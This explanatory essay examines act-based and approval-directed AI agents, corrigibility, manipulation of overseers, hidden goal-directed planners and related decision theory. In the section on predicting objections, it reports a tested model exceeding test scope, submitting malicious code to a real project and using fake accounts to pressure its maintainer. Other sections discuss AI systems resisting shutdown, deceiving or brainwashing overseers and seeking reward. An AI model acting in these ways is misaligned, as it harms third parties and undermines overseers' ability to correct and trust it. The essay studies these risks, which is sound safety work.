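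An act-based agent serves people's short-term preferences, including their preferences about how an AI behaves when they try to correct it. When Hugh presses the off button, Arthur turns himself off because Hugh prefers it. Arthur doesn't need special machinery, new evidence that something is wrong, or delicately balanced incentives to do this. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost all AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He treated systems with preferences about their own utility function as a somewhat pathological exception. Christiano suspected that this exception would be typical of powerful AI, as it is of people.

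An agent might also let Hugh switch it off because it shares his long-term values and has concluded that deferring to him serves them. Christiano considered this far more fragile. If the agent's values differ slightly from Hugh's, it will eventually conclude that deferring no longer serves its own values, and the two become adversaries. The same can happen if the agent's method for inferring Hugh's values is slightly wrong.

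Christiano also expected corrigible agents to become more corrigible over time. An AI that designs a successor generally wants the successor to share its own preferences, so a distorted goal persists or gets worse. A corrigible AI wants the successor to share the overseer's preferences. It may know these only approximately, but it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Christiano compared designing such systems to walking along the bottom of a ravine, whereas many of his colleagues imagined a balance beam. He conceded that some small changes to an AI's mind would still be disastrous, and that designers would have to build agents in which such changes are unlikely.

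One critic doubted that a nearly corrigible AI would always become more corrigible. The critic imagined an AI that decides to help its supervisor unless the supervisor someday tries to hurt a certain other person. The exception looks harmless because the case will probably never come up. But an AI with this exception is no longer corrigible, and it would not want anyone to remove the exception. The critic admitted that this argument relies on a made-up, humanlike character, and thought Christiano's did too. Neither argument is evidence about how trained systems change.

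Defining people's wishes as what they would want on reflection causes a different problem. Earlier work on corrigibility aimed to ensure that an AI shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button. An act-based agent has a reason to resist if it concludes, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that such an agent is corrigible only if people's considered preferences favor that, and he suggested that designers might want to enforce corrigibility anyway, as protection against errors. Without that protection, the agent has to learn that people want to stay in control, and also whose reflection to predict and how that reflection would really go.

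### When the prediction is wrong

Yudkowsky rejected the claim that a roughly right model of people would be safe, according to a comment Christiano left on his own post about act-based agents. A system that learns to predict people might form a generalization such as "the human approves of whatever maximizes expected utility", which could fit all the ordinary cases. But to apply it, the system needs a notion of utility, prior beliefs and a decision theory, and those it has learned will differ from those of real people. In an unusual situation, the action that scores highest by the system's standards might kill the user, and the system would still predict that the user approves.

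Christiano replied that this would be an objectively bad prediction, and that it looks comically bad to a person. He thought the important question was how hard it is for a machine to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He said this might look easy to people only because they are humans predicting humans, but he still thought it was pretty easy to predict that a person won't generally endorse actions that leave him dead.

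"At least uncertain" matters in that reply. Suppose Arthur has two theories of Hugh that fit every rating so far. In one, Hugh cares only about prompt deliveries, and in the other, he also cares about people. Arthur considers locking Hugh out of the building to stop him interrupting the deliveries. That would get a rating of 1 under the delivery-only theory and 0 under the other, while carrying on as usual would get 0.8 under both. If Arthur gives the delivery-only theory a probability p, the expected rating for locking Hugh out is also p, so he does it only if p is above 0.8. Arthur doesn't have to know which theory is right, as long as he gives the other theory a probability of at least 0.2. A predictor that puts all its confidence in one theory lacks this protection.

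Yudkowsky also suggested that Christiano was very anthropocentric to call such predictions easy. Christiano answered in *Corrigibility* that judging whether a described plan misleads somebody is much easier than coming up with a strategically deceptive one. An AI that can invent the deception should therefore be able to predict the objection, and a smarter AI should predict it better. Developers would also get plenty of evidence about this long before they built anything superintelligent.

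Christiano limited this argument mostly to situations like those the system met in training. For other situations, he hoped to rely on adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a system fail and train it on those. He granted that learned corrigibility does not protect adequately if the learning is unreliable. Yudkowsky worried about this kind of unreliability. He thought an AI might seem corrigible while it is weaker than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. In 2026, Byrnes was still asking what happens when the learned substitute for an overseer differs from the real person, and he did not find Christiano's proposed solutions convincing.

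Ryan Carey, another AI safety researcher, agreed that small errors in an agent's predictions might be harmless if the agent draws its actions from roughly the range of things people do. But he argued that if it searches for the action with the highest predicted rating, it is likely to find extreme cases that nobody foresaw, and these could easily be catastrophic.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million of the actions a person might take is disastrous, and that Arthur's predictor mistakenly gives these actions its highest rating. An agent that picks human-like actions at random will choose a disastrous one about once in a million decisions. A quantilizer, which Carey mentions as an alternative to full optimization, picks at random from, say, the best-rated 1% of human-like actions. This multiplies the risk by 100, to one in ten thousand. An agent that examines ten million possible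 actions and takes the best-rated will come across about ten disastrous ones and almost certainly choose one of them.

Carey's point applies differently to different kinds of act-based agent. An imitation learner gets most of the protection but does only the kinds of things people do. An approval-directed agent that searches widely gets little, unless its predictor is accurate about extreme actions or suitably unsure about them. A narrow value learner runs the same risk to the extent that it searches for the best way to serve the aims it has inferred. Arthur's defenders can answer that errors in predicting approval needn't make an agent work against its overseer, though this depends on whether maximizing approval is itself a goal.

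### Predicting an objection and acting on it

Christiano's argument needs an agent that acts on the objections it predicts. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, found a model that often failed to do this. The institute was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test, affecting real people and organizations, in nine of 43 runs. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026)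 reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue its task, with simulated responses to everything it did, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

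With about four additions, the model answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the other six models in this comparison also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed clear evidence of a gap between their answers and their actions. The model that never attacked, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it more often suspected an alignment test.

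In many runs, the models attacked without raising the possibility of harm. Explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers who use such assistants keep these files too. Across all the models, every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They describe this as a form of motivated reasoning, probably directed at completing the task. They suspect the cause is training that favors finishing tasks, but they didn't have the information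 about that training to confirm it.

The same researchers ran a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it didn't, its reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles, such as failing to get an email account. Several other models' reasoning was mainly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. All this evidence comes from cybersecurity tasks, and much of it consists of the models' own answers and written reasoning, which nobody can fully verify.

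When asked directly, a current model can often recognize that a plan would harm someone, which supports Christiano on one point. Mythos 5's behavior shows only that a model can predict disapproval without being moved by it. It doesn't show that Arthur's rule fails, because Anthropic did not build Mythos 5 as an act-based agent. If Arthur follows his rule, his prediction of Hugh's rating determines which action he takes. Training like MONA's doesn't guarantee this, because a network can learn to act without first predicting what the overseer would think.

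## Is an agent that maximizes approval pursuing a goal after all?

Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating, just as a goal-directed agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. One reader asked Christiano whether avoiding this kind of maximization wasn't the whole point. IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects such doubts and sorts them into two kinds. Some skeptics think approval is just another thing to maximize, so an agent that maximizes it will have the usual faults of maximizers. Others worry that a system good enough at predicting approval may contain something that pursues its own goals.

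Picking the top score isn't dangerous in itself, since a program that prints the largest number in a list does the same. The danger depends on what the score measures and how many options the agent searches. The goals that worried Christiano concern the state of the world, and an agent can usually achieve more of such a goal by first gaining money or power. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, treats this pursuit of resources as a consequence of having a long-term goal, not as its defining feature. Arthur's score concerns only the action he is considering. Buying a second van may make tomorrow's deliveries easier, but that affects today's choice only if Hugh would think the van worth buying. Arthur therefore has an objective in the formal sense, but lacks the usual reason to gather resources.

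The number of options is harder to dismiss. A yes-or-no decision has two options, but if Arthur writes a hundred-word email with ten plausible choices for each word, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible drafts. One critic agrees that the problem is mild when there are few options, but expects a clever agent to find seriously misleading ones once an action can be as rich as three paragraphs of English. IssaRice adds that a lot depends on what counts as one action, because Christiano sometimes treats something as large as "help me stay in control" as a single action. An action that large contains a whole plan, and choosing the best-rated plan is much closer to pursuing an outcome.

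Christiano took the objection seriously in *In defense of maximization*. People don't want approved actions for their own sake, he wrote. They use approval as a stand-in for good consequences, and the two are especially likely to come apart at the extremes, where the top-rated action may be one that Hugh has misunderstood. He gave four reasons for being less concerned about this:

- Hugh approves of actions and not of outcomes, which leaves less room for perverse solutions.
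- While judging an action, Hugh can get help from AI systems about as capable as Arthur. For example, he can moderate an argument between two agents with rival proposals.
- Before judging, he can use slightly weaker systems to look for faults in the approval process, especially faults that would do irreversible damage.
- Arthur's reasoning can itself be approval-directed, so that he does what Hugh would approve of at every step instead of searching for the highest rating.

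Only approval-directed reasoning would remove the search for high ratings altogether. Christiano knew of no credible scenario in which maximizing approval was especially problematic, but said he would be more comfortable with systems that don't use their ingenuity to exploit their users. He thought the biggest question was whether approval could plausibly organize the internal workings of an AI.

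### Approving the reasoning as well as the action

Predicting Hugh's ratings takes thought, and Arthur has to choose what to think about. If he runs a calculation because it will help him predict accurately, that is goal-directed behavior on a small scale. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano proposed internal approval-direction, in which Arthur should instead run the calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to run it highly. If Hugh's ratings are coherent, steps that he approves of one by one add up to behavior he approves of, just as steps that each serve a goal add up to behavior that serves it.

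*Abstract approval-direction* describes two ways a designer can organize Arthur's internal steps. In the first, Arthur chooses every step for its effect on V(a), which is again how good Hugh would consider action a to be, upon reflection. Here a is the action Arthur finally takes. In the second, each internal decision i has its own function Vᵢ(aᵢ), which measures how good Hugh would consider step aᵢ at that point.

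Suppose Arthur is writing to a supplier to ask for a discount. Hugh would rate an honest draft 0.8. He would rate a draft that cites an invented offer from a rival supplier 0.95, because he wouldn't check the claim. If all of Arthur's steps serve V(a), he has a reason to look for claims like this, and he sends the dishonest draft.

If Hugh's ratings apply to the steps, Arthur first decides how to begin. Hugh would rate "look up last year's prices" 0.9 and "look for claims that Hugh won't check" 0.05. Arthur looks up the prices, considers how to use them, and ends up with the honest draft. He never has to reject the dishonest one, because no step that Hugh approves of leads to it. In Christiano's words, actions that win only mistaken approval "don't lead to approval for approved reasons".

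One reader could not see how this avoided the errors in Hugh's ratings rather than moving them one level down. In the example, "list the arguments that suppliers respond to" sounds harmless, so Hugh might rate it 0.9 even though the list will include invented offers. Another skeptic, whom IssaRice quotes, argued that an internally approval-directed agent may still do something much like maximizing, with the same problems, unless somebody specifies the mathematics it will use instead. Hugh's disapproval of maximizing is supposed to prevent this.

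Christiano replied to the worry about levels by arguing that the process can end in routines weaker than Hugh. A weak routine is less able to find Hugh's mistakes, so the problem becomes smaller and more familiar at lower levels. This helps if small steps are easier to judge than whole actions, but not if the harm comes from a combination of steps that each look fine. Christiano also noted that an agent made of parts overseen by Hugh may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand. He considered this an advantage because it lets the agent become more capable than its overseer, but it also means that Hugh can't check the combined decision directly.

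Christiano preferred to rate the steps separately, but he thought it would be tolerable if they all served V(a). A flawed internal method of pursuing goals would have little chance to do irreversible harm during one decision, and any resulting bad action would get a low score. He offered one possible exception, in which somebody threatens a part of the AI, such as the unit that manages its memory, into forgetting a crucial fact. The threat would be to run many copies of that unit in settings that reward forgetting. He did not take this very seriously. The supplier email is a more ordinary problem, because Hugh gives the bad action a high score.

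### Where the approvals stop

If every step needs Hugh's approval, so does the step of working out whether he approves, which seems to start an infinite regress. A computer can't evaluate what Hugh would think each time it moves data between registers (small stores inside the processor), because that evaluation would require moving more data.

Christiano answered that approval stops making sense at the level of individual instructions. The computer moves the data because that is the next instruction in the program. Goal-directed agents work the same way. A programmer may choose an instruction because it serves the goal, but the machine carries it out without any belief about the goal. A heuristic, or simple rule for picking the next step, can also work without thoughts of approval. A designer chooses or trains the rule because it tends to produce steps that Hugh likes, and Arthur just follows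 it.

Christiano gave an example from his own programming, a function that chose between two optimization methods at each step using a simple rule that performed only moderately well. He could instead have labeled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his labels. The model could then have chosen A or B, or requested more examples from him. He admitted that approval-directed parts might sometimes be harder to build than goal-directed ones, because there is much more data about what leads to what than about what a user approves of.

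Stopping at fixed code and heuristics ends the regress, but it makes the two kinds of agent look more alike. Christiano expected their heuristics to coincide in many cases, perhaps most. When he asked himself what he wanted a function to do next, he very often began with the end result he wanted. Where the heuristics coincide, the difference is in how designers think about the whole system and which of its properties they try to preserve.

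*Learn policies or goals?* discusses a related objection, that the simplest way to represent a policy is often in terms of a goal. Christiano replied that inferring goals and seeking approval complement each other. For instance, knowing that Hugh wants to win at chess helps a great deal in predicting how he will rate moves. Arthur can use that fact as evidence about Hugh's ratings without wanting to win himself, but training a network to predict the ratings does not guarantee that the network will use the goal only as evidence.

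### Goals inside the predictor

Hugh makes plans, so a machine that predicts him well may have to plan too. Simulating his brain in full physical detail would take far too much computing power. It would take less to infer what Hugh is trying to achieve and plan toward the same goal to see what he would conclude. If he would think about a question for two weeks, the machine also needs to work out which thoughts are worth pursuing, or it will waste computation. A machine that can do this is a competent planner, and it may plan in ways that nobody understands.

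Some researchers doubted that this made predicting people a special problem. A system can learn to predict the weather without engineers building in special faculties for it, and a system might likewise learn to plan well enough to predict planners. That may well be true, but the danger remains, because a system can learn to plan without anyone understanding how it does so.

A very accurate predictor of Hugh's ratings would be safe however it worked, because its predictions would match his real ratings. A moderately accurate one might be unsafe if it is good at planning but mediocre at working out what Hugh wants. It could do well in training and then occasionally recommend a plan that serves some other objective.

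A more extreme possibility is that the predictor contains a process that has its own aim and eventually overpowers the approval-directed layer around it. IssaRice calls such processes "daemons". Suppose two networks reproduce all 10,000 of Hugh's past ratings exactly. One models Hugh and reports the result. The other contains a planner with a different goal, which gives correct answers for as long as that keeps it in use. Both have zero error on the training data, so gradient descent changes neither. The difference appears only when a false answer would serve the planner's goal better. Accurate predictions of Hugh's ratings therefore can't rule out such a planner, though this example doesn't show that training is likely to produce one.

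In 2014, Christiano thought that the most important follow-up question was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behavior internally. He guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed. He was pessimistic about black-box search, in which developers test many possible agents for intelligent behavior with little insight into how they work, for three reasons:

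- There would be too little data on approval.
- The developers would have no control over the agent's internal behavior, which the search would probably optimize for whatever measure of "approval-directedness" guided it.
- An agent that maximized reported approval in tests might not do so elsewhere, just as people don't reliably maximize their reproductive fitness.

Christiano pointed out that the shortage of data and the unreliability outside tests would also be problems for anyone searching for an agent with agreeable goals. In the later note withdrawing his conclusion, he wrote that his main priority was now either to make approval-direction work with black-box search or gradient descent, or to understand exactly what prevented it. He did not answer the three reasons individually there.

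His concern about what a search selects for is still relevant. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* reports signs of "fitness-seeking" in AI systems, meaning roughly that they want whatever training or selection favors. An AI might, for example, want a grader to give its behavior a high score. The essay suggests that developers consider granting wishes that are easy to satisfy, as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously and granting the wishes doesn't make the AI much less useful or risk giving it more ambitious unintended aims. An AI that wants the score has approval as a goal in the full sense, whereas Arthur uses his estimate of a score to choose an action and needn't care whether anyone ever gives it.

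Christiano hoped to shape how an agent thinks as well as what it does. In *Corrigibility*, he was optimistic about agents that learn to reason while people supervise the steps. This supervision could expose a planner with the wrong aim, provided the steps people see are the ones that produce the answer.

### Following a predictor or maximizing a signal

Some defenders of approval-direction argue that following a learned predictor of Hugh's ratings differs from maximizing a signal, because nobody has selected Arthur for collecting as much approval as possible. An agent needs a very specific kind of policy to pursue subgoals such as gaining control. Maximization reliably produces such policies, but they are extremely unlikely to arise otherwise. On this view, a faulty predictor makes Arthur worse at his job but doesn't turn him against people.

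This argument is strong if the predictor's errors are independent, but much weaker if they share a cause. Suppose that seizing a warehouse takes five steps, and that the predictor has a 1% chance of wrongly giving each step the top rating. If the errors are independent, the chance that Arthur takes all five steps is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But the errors may all have the same cause. For example, the predictor may never have learned that Hugh respects other people's property. If there is a 1% chance of that flaw, and it produces all five errors, Arthur has a 1% chance of seizing the warehouse.

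It also depends on Arthur having a separate predictor. If developers train a network directly on the approval its actions receive, as in MONA, they again select it for a high signal, though only one step at a time. One critic expected sufficiently capable agents trained by an overseer to act as if they were maximizing their short-term reward. Even with a separate predictor, a single mistaken top rating can lead Arthur to do harm.

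Byrnes offers human pride as evidence that approval can guide decisions without being the goal of a plan. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, he writes that some people act on their image of themselves as virtuous even when they are sure that nobody will ever find out, or that the people they care most about will despise them for it. He thinks this motive grows out of a lifetime of other people's approval, but that the person isn't planning to win more of it. While considering a plan, the person imagines how somebody they greatly admire would judge it, much as Arthur uses his prediction of Hugh.

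This suggests that a capable mind can work this way at least some of the time, but it doesn't suggest that any known training method would produce one. A commenter also asked what would correct the imagined approval if it stopped matching what is good.

### Stability that comes from Hugh

An agent that has a goal generally has a reason to keep it, because an agent that lost its goal would stop working toward it. Arthur has no such reason of his own to remain approval-directed. Whether he remains so depends on how Hugh would rate changes to the way Arthur makes decisions.

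Suppose an engineer proposes replacing Arthur's rule with the goal of delivering as many parcels as possible. If Hugh would rate the change 0.1 and leaving Arthur alone 0.9, Arthur rejects the proposal. But if Hugh is fed up with late parcels and would rate the change 0.95, Arthur accepts it, and from then on Hugh's ratings no longer guide him. Arthur's rule therefore lasts only as long as Hugh would rate keeping it above changing it, and one bad rating could be enough to replace it.

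Christiano saw this dependence as an advantage. A goal-directed agent wants to know more and become wiser while its goals stay the same. Arthur wants this too, but he also wants Hugh to know more and become wiser. Christiano thought Hugh could do so while his values remained stable. This depends on how reliable the process that makes Hugh wiser is, since it might also change his values.

Arthur also relies on Hugh for principles of reasoning. According to *Abstract approval-direction*, Arthur can use a provisional decision theory or provisional assumptions about probability without trying to make later AI systems share them. He defers to V about what those systems should use. If his current decision theory recommends something repugnant, V will advise against it, as long as people can recognize the problem. But this requires Hugh's principles to determine what Arthur does, which depends on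 how Hugh gives his ratings.

### Two decision theories

*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) defines an approval-directed agent as one whose goal is to maximize the score it receives from an overseer. In the paper's model, the overseer bases the score on how much value she expects the action to produce. The agent needs a decision theory to choose the action with the best expected score, and the overseer needs one to calculate the score. Oesterheld showed when the overseer's decision theory prevails over the agent's.

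Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected value given that the agent takes it, even if the action is only a sign of a good result. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects. The two theories recommend the same action in most situations but not in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969.

An agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 90% of the time has already filled the opaque box. It put in $1,000,000 if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The evidential calculation is:

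- Opaque box alone: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only the opaque box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes. If the probability that the million is there is p, taking only the opaque box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

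Suppose the overseer sees how much money the agent received and then gives it one point per dollar. Her decision theory makes no difference, because she has nothing to estimate. An evidential agent expects 900,000 points from taking only the opaque box and 101,000 from taking both, so it takes only the opaque box. A causal agent expects the second box to add 1,000 points, so it takes both.

Now suppose the overseer sees which boxes the agent took but never sees the money. If she uses evidential decision theory, she gives 900,000 points for taking the opaque box alone and 101,000 for taking both. If she uses causal decision theory and thinks the million was equally likely to be there or not, she gives 500,000 for the opaque box alone and 501,000 for both. The overseer calculates the score from the agent's choice, so the choice causes the score. A causal agent and an evidential agent therefore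 agree on which choice scores higher, and both do what the overseer's theory recommends.

| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | Takes both | Takes both |
| Causal | Evidential | Takes both | Takes opaque box alone |
| Evidential | Causal | Takes opaque box alone | Takes both |
| Evidential | Evidential | Takes opaque box alone | Takes opaque box alone |

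In Oesterheld's notation, an evidential agent maximizes E[R | a], its expected score given that it takes action a. A causal agent maximizes E[R | do(a)], where do(a) means that something outside the situation sets the action to a, so the action is no longer evidence about earlier events. When the overseer sees only the choice, the two quantities are equal, because the choice is connected to the score only through her seeing the choice.

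If the agent takes both boxes, an overseer who believes in causal decision theory agrees that it probably received only $1,000, and her honest estimate of the average payout is $101,000. But if she bases her scores on such estimates, she gives the agent an incentive to take only the opaque box, which she considers a mistake. To encourage it to take both boxes, she has to give that choice 501,000 points, even though she expects a much smaller payout.

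An agent dealing with a copy of itself faces a problem similar to Newcomb's, because its own choice is evidence of what the copy will do. Software is easy to copy, and Oesterheld thinks such cases will plausibly become important in practice in the longer term. His proof covers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world, with an overseer who knows everything the agent knows. He left open whether the result extends to sequences of decisions, and which decision theory, if any, describes current reinforcement learning algorithms.

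Oesterheld concluded that designers who want the overseer to settle questions of decision theory must have her score each action before she learns anything new about the world. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. If she considers the action and its results, the designers have to get both her decision theory and the agent's right. Christiano's strictest version of approval-direction meets Oesterheld's condition, because Hugh judges the action without seeing its consequences. But if Hugh rates actions in hindsight, as Christiano's first post allowed, Arthur's own decision theory can again affect what he does.

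## Would the agent mislead or manipulate its overseer?

If Hugh rates an action before he sees its results, Arthur can't improve the rating by faking the results. But Hugh still has to find out what the action is, and he may approve of it because of how Arthur describes it. Arthur might also do something that changes Hugh and raises his later ratings, or somebody else might take control of the ratings. Arthur's rule protects Hugh in only some of these cases, which Christiano and his readers began discussing in 2014.

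### Persuasive descriptions and small actions

One reader imagined a simulated Hugh in a box. For each action open to Arthur, a copy of him reads a description and turns a dial to show how much he approves. Arthur then takes the action with the highest setting. The reader argued that if the descriptions can be long, the search will eventually find one that brainwashes Hugh into turning the dial all the way up.

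Arthur's rule doesn't stop him from choosing an action whose description hypnotizes Hugh into rating it highly, because Arthur goes by the rating alone. Christiano replied that Arthur would find such a description only if he searched over whole sequences of actions and Hugh rated each sequence in one go. He also pointed out that the damage would come from Hugh reading about the sequence, and that carrying it out need not have bad consequences. This is only partly reassuring, because a rating produced by hypnosis doesn't indicate whether the action is useful, pointless or disastrous.

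Christiano's main safeguard was to keep actions small. If Arthur writes a message as a string of bits, each bit can count as one action. Suppose the message is 40 bits long. There are 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible messages, and suppose exactly one would trick Hugh into giving it the top rating. If Arthur compares whole messages, he finds that one and sends it. If he chooses one bit at a time, he compares only two complete messages, at the last step. His chance of coming across the deceptive one is about one in 550 billion, unless the ratings of the earlier bits lead him toward it.

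Small actions also make it harder for Arthur to seize control, because no single action can contain the whole plan. Hugh rates each step and can object when he sees where the steps are going. But what counts as one step depends on Arthur's learned model of the world. A reader gave the example of an action that immediately cuts the connection to the terminal where Hugh enters his ratings. Arthur could then take as long as he needed to get control of the terminal.

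Another reader objected that people don't approve of actions in isolation. If Arthur proposes to move his foot a little to the left, Hugh can think for hours without learning whether this is a good idea, even if it is the first step toward releasing a deadly virus. Hugh therefore has to know the plan a step belongs to. But once Arthur describes whole plans, he can again search for a description that sways Hugh. Christiano accepted this but thought the problem would be easier in that form, because Hugh can take precautions such as watching Arthur carry out the plan.

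### Changing Hugh to get better ratings

Suppose Arthur can either carry on with his work or show Hugh an argument that would give Hugh an alien set of values. Hugh would hate the idea now, but would love it afterwards. The ratings might look like this:

| Who gives the rating | Carry on | Manipulate Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is now | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hugh after the manipulation | 0.1 | 1 |

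A reward maximizer that looks only one step ahead compares the rewards it would actually receive. It would earn 0.9 by carrying on, which leaves Hugh as he is, and 1 by manipulating him, so it manipulates him. Arthur instead estimates the probability p that he will manipulate Hugh, and uses that same estimate to predict both ratings. The expected rating is then 0.9 − 0.8p for carrying on and 0.1 + 0.9p for manipulation, so Arthur chooses manipulation only if p is above about 0.47.

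This makes Arthur's choice depend on what he expects himself to do. If he is sure he won't manipulate Hugh, carrying on scores 0.9 and manipulation scores 0.1. If he is sure he will, manipulation scores 1 and carrying on scores 0.1. In both cases he then does what he expected. Christiano thought it was hard to know which would happen, and that lower-level parts of the agent would have to determine the outcome. The danger is greater if people can enter ratings for past actions. Arthur might then expect his future self to seize the terminal and give high ratings to everything that led up to the seizure, which would give him a reason to start working toward it now.

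The circularity disappears if Hugh's rating of an action is defined as the rating he would give if Arthur did not take it. Only the first row of the table then matters, and carrying on is the better choice whatever Arthur believes about himself. Christiano considered this definition, along with keeping actions small, a more important protection than the difference between Arthur and a reward maximizer. The definition still doesn't protect Hugh from the effects of earlier actions. If a month of Arthur's emails has gradually made Hugh more trusting, his ratings today reflect that trust. Hugh might also approve of an attempt to influence his judgment.

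### Outsiders and wrong overseers

Christiano concluded that the main remaining threat to the ratings came from other people. Suppose a rival firm plans to take over the terminal on Friday and give a rating of 1 to everything Arthur did that week to help the firm. On Monday, Arthur decides whether to lock the door to the terminal room. Hugh would rate locking it 1 and leaving it open 0, while the firm would do the opposite. If Arthur thinks there is an 80% chance that the firm's ratings will count instead of Hugh's, the expected rating is 0.8 for leaving the door open and 0.2 for locking it. Arthur therefore leaves it open, which makes the takeover more likely.

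Asking how Hugh would rate an action that Arthur did not take helps little here, because the firm may succeed whatever Arthur does. Arthur is safe from the firm only if approval means Hugh's judgment, not that of whoever is at the terminal. One reader thought a manipulator would find it easier to persuade Hugh to hand over the job of overseer than to influence every decision. The reader suggested that Arthur refuse to change overseers, unless perhaps an outside observer agrees. The manipulator would then have to fool several people, but the rule would also hinder Christiano's plan to replace Hugh with better overseers over time.

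A programmer could also specify the wrong overseer by accident. If the definition of "Hugh" picks out some other intelligent being, that being has a reason to approve of actions that look sensible to the real Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would notice the mistake and correct it, and the being would lose its influence. Arthur could then follow his rule perfectly and deceive Hugh as a result. But Christiano thought a failed attempt to specify Hugh was unlikely to pick out another mind of similar ability, and would more probably produce harmless nonsense. He expected most of the exceptions to be obscure, and thought such problems were especially likely in an agent that learned approval from examples.

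Hugh's judgment may also change even if no one interferes, because long reflection can shift his priorities. Limiting him to a few hours of thought reduces this risk. But as AI systems improved, their overseers would have to become more powerful and perhaps more exotic. Christiano hoped to make these changes gradually, each with help from the assistants available at the time. This keeps each change small, but many small changes could still add up to a result Hugh wouldn't now endorse.

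### Judging plans by the present overseer

Several of these protections amount to asking Hugh as he is now. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* compares this with how an agent can avoid tampering with its own goal. A parcel robot trying to raise its future score would, if it could, rewrite its utility function so that every outcome scored a million points. If the robot instead judged plans by its present function, it would reject the rewrite because fewer parcels would arrive on time. Demski calls this tampering problem the "easy problem of wireheading" because building the function into how the robot evaluates plans solves it.

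The "hard problem" arises when the agent is supposed to satisfy a person. Designers have no finished function to build in, and an agent that tries to maximize the approval people will express has a reason to manipulate them. Approval-direction uses the overseer's current judgment as the function, so a plan to brainwash the overseer, Hugh, gets the low rating he would give it today.

Demski noted that this leaves open how such an agent can compete with agents that plan ahead, and how anyone can trust the agent's learned model of human judgment. MONA tries to solve the first problem by relying on the overseer's foresight.

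He illustrated a related difficulty with a machine that learns from examples what it means to build a bridge. If it judges success by its camera images, it can succeed by showing the camera a video of a bridge. Its designers can label such tricks as failures, but they can't anticipate all of them. They might instead have it learn a model of the physical world and apply the labels to that, so that a video no longer counts as a bridge. But the machine could then learn that "building a bridge" means whatever its trainers labeled as building a bridge. This fits the examples at least as well as the intended meaning, and further labels can't rule it out, because any label the trainers add will fit it too.

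Arthur faces the same ambiguity. If all his ratings come from Hugh typing at a terminal, "what Hugh thinks" and "what someone types" explain them equally well. If Hugh sometimes mistypes, the second fits better. If Arthur learns the second explanation, he has a reason to care who is at the terminal, even though his designers meant him to consult the present Hugh.

Demski suggested asking people to classify made-up examples, including some from imaginary worlds where nobody is judging bridges. Hugh could rate a story where a burglar steals a parcel and then types in a 1. If Hugh rates the theft 0, Arthur learns that the number on the terminal is not what matters. But people can correct an AI's concepts this way only if the AI explains them in terms people can understand, which Demski regarded as a large problem in itself.

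Demski also described a case in which the easy problem turns back into the hard one. An AI may have a fixed goal that it can't fully calculate, such as doing what an ideal society would decide after long deliberation. If the imagined society contains a copy of the AI, the AI could conclude that its copy should take over the deliberation and make the goal easy to satisfy. Something similar could happen if Hugh's hypothetical deliberation includes AI assistants like Arthur. Demski tentatively suggested that the AI should ignore any influence its choices have on its own estimate of what is good.

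One critic rejected the whole analysis, arguing that it misunderstands reinforcement learning. The critic said that rewards shape an agent's habits during training, but the agent doesn't necessarily try to get rewards. If it comes to care about making diamonds before it learns that it is in training, it may go on caring about diamonds. Demski agreed that such agents don't necessarily pursue reward. But he worried that no reward can count against an agent that has come to pursue reward, since an accurate model of where rewards come from will always predict them at least as well as any other model. The critic replied that the order in which an agent learns things might prevent this. Demski doubted that the order matters much in large neural networks, though he was not very confident.

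### An example from human pride

Byrnes's example of pride, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, also shows how judging plans by the overseer's present opinion could prevent manipulation. A man called Alex greatly admires a person called Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love to win Hugh's approval, and might be able to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. The trick would impress the real Hugh later, but when Alex considers it, he imagines Hugh being appalled. The plan therefore feels bad to Alex now, which pushes him to drop it.

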